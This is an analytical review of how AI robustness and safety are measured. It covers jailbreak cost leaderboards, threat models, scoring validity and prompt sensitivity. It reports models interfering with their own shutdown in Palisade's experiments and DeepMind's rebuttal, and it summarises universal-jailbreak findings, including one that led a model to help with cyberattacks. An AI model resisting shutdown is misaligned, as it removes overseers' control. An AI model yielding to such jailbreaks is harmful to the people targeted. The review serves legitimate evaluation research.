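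In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million variants. The team drew 1,000 at random and called a variant universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They also tried 500 variants that experts had assembled from the same blocks.

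| Model (July 2026) | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the last two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a statistical estimate: someone using the same method would probably have to spend at least about $14,000 to find such a jailbreak, if one exists among the variants.

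The prices depend on the searcher as well as the model. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants were universal, compared with 77% of the experts' variants. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with an expert's judgment would need far fewer tries than the random price is based on, but would have to supply that judgment or pay for it.

The price also still depends on a list of prompts, because it covers only variants built from the 67 blocks. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the model's replies, the kind that proved so effective in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. They say that failing their standard shows a lack of defences that other companies already use, but that passing it doesn't show that a model is secure. Their caution was justified, because less than a week after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned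 a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The amount of computing an attack needs can also mislead testers. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the language model itself to judge how natural a prompt is. The best attack succeeded on 62% of requests against either filter, but it took about 4.5 times as much computing against the second, because each try required running the large model. A tester with a small fixed computing budget might have concluded that the second filter was stronger, which Boreiko and colleagues call a false sense of robustness.

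In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing the single budget with a curve that shows the risk at each amount of compute. They object to fixed query limits because one query can use far more compute under one method than under another. If a filter only slowed attackers down, the curve would show them eventually reaching the same success rate as without the filter, but with more compute.

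Effort can therefore replace a list of allowed prompts only if the claim also describes the attacker. *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting that description in a profile that software can read. It records the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the system, how many queries they may send, whether they must avoid detection, whether they get one turn or several, and their budget in tokens, time or money. A profile could specify an outsider who sees only the replies, has 200 queries and $50, and doesn't need to avoid detection. Testing software can then hold those conditions constant across attacks and defences. This is difficult with existing collections of jailbreaks because they seldom record the resources an attack used or the conditions it required.

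### If no model is robust

Critics object that, on this view, every robustness claim is false and a careful developer can't make one, because somebody will break any model given enough time. Anthropic concedes this premise, writing that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

The objection succeeds against claims that place no limit on the attacker, but few people in security make such claims. Cryptographers assume that the attacker has limited computing power, and their claims are still informative. Gilmer and colleagues say a useful threat model should be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack always succeeds and no practical defence does either. Anthropic says it aims only to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive. A cheap universal jailbreak would disprove the claim that it had done so.

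Nasr and colleagues accept fewer limits on the attacker. Breaking good cryptography takes more computing than anyone has, but many attackers can rent a cluster of processors for a day. They therefore ask whether a defence can be broken at all, and leave the question of how much computing it takes to later work. This suits a researcher who wants to know if an idea for a defence is sound. A company that must decide whether to release a model this month, with some defence or none, would find it more useful to know how much computing an attack takes.

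But a measured cost is weaker than a cryptographer's limit. If testers break a model for $278, the cheapest attack costs at most that much, and possibly much less. If they fail, they have learned only that their own methods and budget were not enough, and someone else's new idea could suddenly lower the cost. The measured cost also applies only to the first person to find the attack. Once a jailbreak is on a public forum, others can use it for free, which is why Anthropic scores discoverability separately.

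A model that refused every request would satisfy any threat model of this kind, so the claim also needs a limit on the harm to honest users. During the June dispute, before the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and a threat model does not determine how many is too many.

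## The view that the claim itself decides

Testing a filter with jailbreaks can't measure how often it blocks harmless requests from honest users. Researchers who apply ideas about measurement from the social sciences generalize from cases like this. In their view, whether a prompt change is reasonable to include in a test depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the results, so the tester has to state the intended conclusion before choosing the prompts.

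On this view, each of the other three is right for a different kind of claim. A claim about skill should be tested with changes that leave the right answer the same, a claim about failures in use with real prompts in their real proportions, and a claim about security with anything the attacker could send. People who disagree about which changes are fair may have different claims in mind.

### What a success rate estimates

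Chouldechova and colleagues develop this view for jailbreak research, starting from an imaginary clinical trial. After three years, 40% of the patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% on a new one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. To learn about other patients, doctors treat the percentages as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. The quantity that a measured number is meant to estimate is called the estimand. To call the new treatment better, doctors must also judge that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, given side effects and cost.

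If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, adding patients would not have fixed the comparison, because the two estimands differ. No serious medical researchers would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies often contain the equivalent mistake.

A trial has a population of patients to generalise to, but a jailbreak test has no ready-made population of attacks. Its authors have to define one. Chouldechova and colleagues propose doing so with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

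- success criteria: a rule for which replies to a given request count as undesirable
- a goal distribution: the harmful requests of interest, each with its probability
- conditions: the attacker's constraints, resources and information, and anything else that governs the attempt

The conditions cover much of what a security researcher would put in a threat model. The goal distribution also specifies how likely each request is, so that a measured success rate can estimate a well-defined probability. That probability depends too on the aggregation rule, which determines, for example, whether one success in many tries counts as a success overall.

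Testers never have the actual success criteria or goal distribution, so they use a judge model in place of the criteria and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing and bear on the claim, and measurement validity means that the test measures them.

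A precise definition can still be bad. A tester could count a reply as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety.

Using identical prompts doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the same test no longer measures the same thing. Sometimes the prompts have to differ. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate prompts in English and French.

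### A lead of 0.89 to 0.31

One of their examples comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat. The success rates were 0.89 and 0.31 respectively, a difference that looks decisive.

The new method collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and the judge then graded it. The established method collected one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as the share of requests with at least one success among 392 replies. This simplifies the procedure slightly, but the simplification made only a modest difference in their rerun.

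A request that seldom succeeds on a single try will often succeed at least once in 392 tries. The new method could therefore have won by a wide margin without being any better on a single try. The established method produces a series of 500 altered versions of each request, and the study used only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting the established method as successful if any of 392 of those versions succeeds. Until someone does this, the published figures don't show which method is more effective.

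Their next example is a 2024 study in which Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The study counted a request as achieved if any of about 50 tries succeeded, but for the baseline it tried each unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60% on Llama 2.

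The five-point gap means little, because the two teams used different judges. The repeated requests ran at an unusually high temperature of 2.0, which people using an ordinary chat product generally can't choose. But for an attacker who can choose it, the result leaves little evidence that most of these methods work better than repeating the request.

### Ten requests about politics

The same 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, raise a validity problem. Each was written to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Sent once without any jailbreak, they already "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, so either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

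Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Most of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something, without giving enough detail for it to do so. When asked if it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 responded that it could help and requested more information. The response seems to be about a marketing campaign.

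Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly banned it. The check of the ten requests is one team's reading of the policy, and a strict reader could count all seven borderline cases as violations. But a conclusion about breaking the policy shouldn't depend on how someone judges seven cases out of ten.

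Testing more wordings wouldn't have shown that the success rate didn't measure violations. A model might give the same helpful reply to every paraphrase of "Can you help with my campaign?", and the rate would stay the same.

Nobody had matched the requests for difficulty, which also weakens the ranking of categories. With ten handwritten requests, a higher rate for politics may mean only that the political ones were easier to comply with. If each category's requests came from real users in their real proportions, a higher rate would at least mean that the model misbehaves more often on the political requests it receives.

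### Separating wording, format and judge

Education researchers faced a similar problem long before language models. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the essay topic and the person marking it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to measure how much each contributes. *Brittlebench* splits its variance only between the question and the prompt version, whereas a generalizability study can separate the effects of wording, format and judge.

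Such a study begins by defining a "universe of admissible observations". *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*, which applies the method to trainee teachers, defines this as every observation a decision maker would accept as a substitute for the one in hand. In a 1992 teaching text, Brennan (*Generalizability Theory*) stresses that the investigator chooses the universe and that the theory doesn't supply it. Other people need the investigator's description of it to judge whether the results bear on their own concerns.

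Brennan's invented example has students, essay topics and raters. The arithmetic is the same for models, prompt wordings and judge models:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.25 |
| Wording | 0.06 |
| Judge | 0.02 |
| Model × wording | 0.15 |
| Model × judge | 0.04 |
| Wording × judge | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The "wording" row reflects wordings that are harder for every model, while the "model × wording" row reflects wordings that suit some models better than others and so change the models' ranking. Adding format as another source of variation would bring the table to 15 rows, because format would have its own row and its own interactions.

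Suppose a tester averages each model's score over three wordings and two judges. Averaging divides each interaction by the number of conditions it involves, so the error in the models' relative positions is:

0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in these average scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

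Now suppose a second tester has the same data but makes a claim about these three wordings only, perhaps because a product uses no others. Differences between models on those wordings are then part of what the tester wants to know. The 0.05 from "model × wording" moves from the error to the signal:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88

Nothing has changed except the claim. Brennan warns that the second tester can't conclude anything about other prompts.

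The coefficient changes again if the claim is about a fixed limit, such as a failure rate below 5%, rather than how the models rank. A wording that is harder for every model then adds to the error, which rises to 0.12, and the coefficient for the first tester falls to 0.68.

### Results for language models

In August 2026, Hung (*How much of a measured AI preference is the model*) applied the theory to studies that ask models what they prefer, for example about being shut down or losing their memories. Hung asked eight models about 15 such outcomes in five prompt formats, five times each. The formats included choosing between two situations, giving an exchange rate between outcomes, and predicting the model's own choice. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

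Most of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's (87.6%) changed with the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and never more than 44%. The generalizability coefficient was 0.35 for all five formats and five repeats, but 0.05 for one format used once. Doubling the repeats would raise the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

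Testing 38 formats may not measure anything worth knowing. The models' average ranking of the outcomes under the two-way choice had a correlation of −0.29 with their ranking under a format that described costs in words. If those formats measure different things, averaging over many of them gives a reliable figure for a mixture. Hung's practical conclusion, that a claim about what a model prefers should name the format that produced it, avoids this problem. The one clear exception was the differences between the models on human oversight, which held up well across formats, with a coefficient of 0.89.

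Messing (2026) applied the theory to safety ratings in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judge models rated 141 replies under several wordings of the judging instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and judges' disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%, so rewording affected the judges differently. The large swings in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* came from a single judge, which may be why wording looked much more important there.

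*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern across several languages. The judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and their interaction 5.6%.

Messing also shows why a larger test can mislead. He used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies, and had judge models score the same pairs. With 2,000 comparisons, a standard 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording contained the true value only 78% of the time. More comparisons narrow the interval around the average for that judge and wording, but the claim also covers other judges and wordings.

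All these percentages depend on which variants the researcher includes. Messing requires variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, four wordings met these requirements and together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and got cut off. Including it, and marking those replies wrong, would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

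Excluding the fifth wording makes sense if the claim is about academic knowledge. A company whose customers write their own questions would want to include it. Messing reports the figures with and without it, so the result is useful in both cases.

The theory also assumes that the tested conditions are a random sample from the universe, which is rarely true of prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from all commonly used strategies, but there is no list of such strategies to sample from. Random sampling is possible when a set of rules generates the prompts, as FormatSpread's grammar does for formats.

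Small samples are a problem even when the universe is clearly defined. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four kinds of supporting software. The coefficient for the models' overall positions was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the true value could be anything from useless to very good.

### Validity in published benchmarks

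A high coefficient shows that a result would repeat, but the result may not measure what its name suggests. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech and so can give precise but incomplete results. The coefficient does not show what psychologists call construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

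Bean and colleagues treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was easily available, while 17.1% drew at least some of their questions at random. Convenient data can limit a claim in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

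They recommend adding reworded questions, since exams written for people seldom ask the same thing twice. On this view, rewordings are only one part of a representative sample, and adding 50 paraphrases of each question would not make a benchmark representative if its original questions were chosen for convenience.

When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review's sample leaves out companies' internal tests. But the review supports the complaint in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues' *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that people use narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, as evidence for grand claims about general reasoning.

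### Who chooses the claim?

Critics can object that this only moves the argument to the choice of claim, which is usually made by the developer or researcher whose work is being judged. In Brennan's example, simply narrowing the claim to three wordings raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, which makes a narrow claim tempting. A developer could also pick success criteria that catch only the worst replies and a list of goals that its model handles well. The resulting claim could be coherent and valid but almost worthless, and most readers would notice only the word "robust".

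The reply is that people can contest a claim once someone has stated it. Chouldechova and colleagues could check the ten political requests because Chu and colleagues had published them and OpenAI had published its policy. They could do much less with many other papers, where the definition of success was ambiguous and the code left out the calculation. Such gaps often can't be filled later unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

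Stating the claim also lets more people join the argument. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, partly for this reason. A nurse can dispute a definition of dangerous medical advice without knowing what a sampling temperature is.

The timing of the claim matters because a researcher who sees the results first can choose a claim that fits them. Hung recorded his predictions and main analysis rules before collecting the data. He predicted that every pair of formats would agree at least weakly, and reported that two pairs didn't. The records were in the study's own files, not a public registry, so readers have to trust the dates.

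The reply answers the charge that the view is empty, but it doesn't make a narrow claim more useful. Contesting a claim also requires time and access to the data, and a developer can ignore the criticism. Measurement theory can show that a claim about three fixed wordings doesn't cover a fourth, but it can't show that a company's customers need the broader claim.

Testers often explore a model just to see what goes wrong, with no claim to state in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their requirements unless someone uses the results to calculate a rate for comparison. One harmful reply found this way refutes a claim that the model never gives one, even if nobody had thought of that prompt when the claim was made.

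## Does a changed answer show a fault in the model or in the test?

A model's score can fall after a prompt change because its answers got worse, or because the scoring program stopped recognising good ones. Someone who judges prompt changes by the right answer will blame the model only in the first case. Someone who judges them by real use can also blame it in the second. If a shop's software accepts only a single letter and the model writes a sentence, the product breaks even if the sentence is sensible.

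### Right answers marked wrong

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how replies are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions but not the questions. In multiple-choice tests, the templates also varied the option labels and the requested reply format. The team scored the replies by fixed rules where possible, and also with a judge model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

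In one of their examples, from a reading test, the correct answer is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". The fixed rule counts shared words, and only one of the two matches, so the reply scores 0.5 instead of 1. A template that happened to encourage digits would raise the score, even though the original reply was already correct.

In the multiple-choice tests, the fixed rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as the next piece of text, without using a written reply. But one template includes an instruction to begin the reply with "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may not reflect the option it would choose.

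On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 0.25, the level of guessing, to 0.90. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 under the fixed rule and 0.005 with the judge model. The models' rankings also became steadier with the judge model, as the table shows for the four open-weight models.

| Test | Rank correlation between templates, fixed rule | Rank correlation between templates, judge model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
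|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The improvement on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is smaller than the paper's main figure of 0.90 suggests. That figure includes three commercial models, which probably scored well above the others and so made the ranking easier to reproduce.

For the last column, three students graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of these tests, under every template. For almost half of the GPQA questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. Across all six benchmarks, this happened for 27% of questions. A person wouldn't mark "Fifty years" wrong, so rigid scoring can't explain these changes.

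Hua and colleagues read the same figures as evidence of stability. One exception among 12 templates is indeed enough to count against a question, but a steady average can also result from gains and losses that cancel out.

A judge model isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. (The templates there differed mainly in short labels such as "Problem" or "Task" and in the worked examples, so this was an easy test.)

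### Typos still cost accuracy

Newer models still lose accuracy when the question itself contains mistakes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in one word out of ten. Over four tests of 100 questions each, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. *Brittlebench* found losses of 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 under much heavier typos.

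The choice of models doesn't explain the difference from Hua and colleagues' result. Both teams tested Gemma 2 9B, which hardly varied across templates on ARC-Challenge when a judge scored its answers but lost an average of 12.4 points when prompts contained typos. Llama 2, from 2023, also varied much less across templates when the judge scored it, so this steadiness isn't limited to recent models.

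The kind of prompt change explains more. Zhu and colleagues also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", and the accuracy of their four open-weight models barely changed. The models and scoring were the same as in the typo tests, so the difference in results must come from the prompt change. The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* contained no typos and left every question intact.

Scoring may still account for part of the loss. On the mathematics problems, the scoring program extracted a final number in a fixed format, and typos might make a model follow that format less often. Having a judge model score the same replies could test this.

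Some of the lost accuracy is clearly a fault in the test. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that four open-weight models had solved and swapped neighbouring characters in some words. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that calculates correctly with 84 gets no credit for solving the problem it received. But GPT-5.4 also lost 16 points under keyboard typos on a test of everyday physical common sense, where numbers seldom matter.

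They attribute the rest to the way a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens. In one experiment, the team damaged either the part of a problem needed to solve it or an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and by 2.5 points in the second, though the smaller drop could be chance.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the main experiment, keyboard typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 18 points. In a controlled comparison that used the same benchmark and typo rate, they lowered it by only five. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is a reason to be wary of quoting either figure as the effect of typos.

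### Judge models also depend on wording

Replacing a fixed rule with a judge model adds another prompt, the judge's own instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* isolates their effect by collecting one DeepSeek V3 reply to each of 400 harmful requests and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade those replies under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek can't have caused this variation, because its replies were the same each time.

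Small differences in wording coincided with large differences in strictness. The rate was 15.3% when the instructions introduced the judge as "a senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when a version with the same structure called it "a seasoned content safety specialist".

Most of the disagreement was about copyright, however. Across the six models in the study, the measured rate for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points between versions. No other category's rate changed by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for chemical and biological harm changed by 4.3. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges are inconsistent about what counts as copying a protected text, but much weaker evidence that they are inconsistent about weapons advice. It also has no human labels, so it can't show which version was right.

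Hua and colleagues found their judges far steadier. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores hardly changed. But their judges had the correct answer and only had to check whether a reply matched it. A safety judge has no such answer and must decide whether a reply is harmful. That task is harder, so their result is a poor reason to trust safety judges.

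In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) respond directly to Hua and colleagues by measuring how much a judge model's verdict depends on wording. They tested 25 judge models on 880 items across four tasks, including deciding whether a statement is true and rating a summary's coherence from one to five. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect passed the team's threshold for practical importance on only two. It was largest for the coherence ratings.

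A test can create apparent instability. In an earlier version of their benchmark, one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that followed both templates correctly appeared to contradict itself. The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

A judge or a model may also change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore had each judge grade every item four times: with wording A, with A again, with wording B, and with B again. Their measure is:

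effect of rewording = agreement between A and B − agreement between repeats

If a judge agrees with itself 96% of the time when the same prompt is repeated and 90% of the time when the prompt is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by six points. Without the repeats, a reader might attribute all ten points of disagreement to the wording.

The subtraction fails for very noisy judges. A judge that chose between two labels by coin toss would agree with itself half the time whether or not the wording changed, so rewording would appear to have no effect. The team therefore draws no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

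The same control matters for models that answer questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time. The chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is then:

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model is right 90% of the time, two independent runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness 18% of the time. If a new wording lowers the probability to 80%, an original run and a reworded run will differ 26% of the time. The wording accounts for only eight of those 26 percentage points, but a study that ran each prompt once could measure just the total.

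Repeats also complete the variance formula in *Brittlebench*, which had to leave chance inside its measure of prompt sensitivity. With R for the run, an appendix to the paper gives three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

A model's scores vary with the difficulty of the question and with the prompt, and they also vary from run to run. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time on half of its many wordings and 70% of the time on the other half, the variance due to wording is 0.01 and the variance between runs is 0.15. A researcher who ran each wording only once would attribute the whole 0.16 to the prompt.

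Switching off random sampling doesn't fully solve this. Commercial models can still give different replies to the same prompt. Also, a model that always picks its most probable answer will change its answer if a tiny edit shifts the probabilities of two options from 51–49 to 49–51, but not if a larger edit shifts them from 95–5 to 85–15. Repeated sampling, which the ARENA team used for its base prompts, would show that the second shift is larger.

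Repeats can show whether an edit matters at all. Some claims, such as a claim of gender bias, also need paraphrases, which can show whether changing the gender matters more than other edits do. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias.

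This comparison can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies, they found clear gender bias, because the changes went consistently in one direction.

### Are people any steadier?

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same reworded instructions to paid annotators and to five open-weight models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it. Ten people answered each version of each item, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times.

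On a scale where zero means identical sets of answers, the average distance from the original version was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. People may look less steady here partly because two groups of ten people will give noticeably different answers even under identical instructions. A second group given the original wording, the human equivalent of a repeated run, would have shown how much of the 0.32 was chance.

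The variation between versions is more informative. The distance for people stayed close to 0.32 across versions, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation for models was 0.14, so the choice of version mattered much more for them. New sets of answer labels shifted the results for both groups.

Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed label order affect people less than models. But in the study's significance tests, reversing the labels still shifted people's ratings of offensiveness, and typos in the labels shifted their choice of emotion.

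Human answers are useful evidence about the test. If careful readers also change their answers after an edit, the edit may have made the question unclear or changed its meaning. If only a model's answer changes, the fault is more likely to be in the model. This gives some support to treating sensitivity to ordinary typos as a fault in the model.

Human variation is harder to defend as the standard for how steady a model should be. A company that uses a model to imitate survey respondents may want its answers to shift as people's do, but a hospital that uses one to check doses will want it to be steadier than a tired nurse. The study also compares groups of different people with one model that answers repeatedly. Testing whether an individual is as consistent as a model would require giving the same person both versions of the prompt, far enough apart that they had forgotten their first answer.

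### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies the prompt, the model and the scoring together while also repeating each run. An experiment that did so could start with 200 questions that have known answers. Each question would appear in its original form and in 20 variants, five each with new instructions, paraphrasing, filler, and typos that don't change any numbers. Running every prompt five times would produce 21,000 replies per model.

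A strict rule, a more flexible rule, and several judge models would then grade the same stored replies. Each judge model would use several wordings of its instructions and grade twice. People would grade a random sample of the replies, and a separate group of people would answer the original and altered questions.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores differ between prompts under the strict rule but not when people grade | The scoring rule |
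| Scores differ when people grade, by more than repeated runs do | The model |
| The same replies get different scores when the judge's instructions change | The judge |
| People's own answers also change with the prompt | The edit changed the question or made it unclear |

Several causes could be present at once, and the design would show how large an effect each one has for each kind of prompt change. Comparing results question by question would help it detect smaller effects. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired ones.

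Human grading would be affordable for questions like these. The three students in Hua and colleagues' study each graded 3,600 answers in about six hours, for a $75 gift card. Safety tests would cost more, since graders would have to read longer replies and would sometimes need expert knowledge. They would also need to agree on what counts as harm. If their grades for a paraphrased song lyric varied as much as the judge's did across its 12 sets of instructions, researchers could measure the disagreement but couldn't tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

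## When does a reworded prompt ask a different question?

People can disagree about what a prompt means before anyone grades a reply. Suppose an instruction has two reasonable readings, and the model's bad behaviour disappears when a tester rewrites the instruction so that only one remains. One researcher may conclude that the model behaves well only when the wording is careful, and another that the original prompt was never a clear request for good behaviour.

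Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They examined studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test, a values questionnaire with 62 political statements. The test offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and most of the studies forced the model to pick one. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again when they could write freely. Asking whether a model agrees with a statement is a different question from asking what it thinks, so these differences alone don't show that the models are inconsistent. But the answers also changed depending on how researchers forced the choice, which is harder to attribute to a different question.

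### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, started a longer dispute in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems, which they requested one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown. In the first 100 runs with OpenAI's o3, nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown, and it interfered in 79 of them.

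Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied. Critics objected that the models had received conflicting orders, since a shutdown would stop them from finishing the problems.

In July 2025 Palisade responded with more explicit prompts. In one, it asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". In the strongest, it added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't end it. With the prompt that mentioned the unfinished task, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.

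Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The company's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each prompt. Only an immediate request for the next problem counted as compliance, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction, and in 84% when the prompt warned of a possible shutdown notice and told the model to comply.

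The next prompt put the shutdown instruction above all others and added an explanation that complying meant continuing to request problems. Compliance rose 16 points to 100%. The explanation may have mattered as much as the priority, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Since both changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

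The team also tried to bring the resistance back by telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it after the shutdown, but Gemini still complied every time. The same prompts worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. This was a useful check because the team had developed the wording on Gemini. In another control, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation.

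### Similar wording, different results

Palisade replied that similar wording had not brought every model to zero. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its version of the test, they did work less well than Google DeepMind's own prompts.

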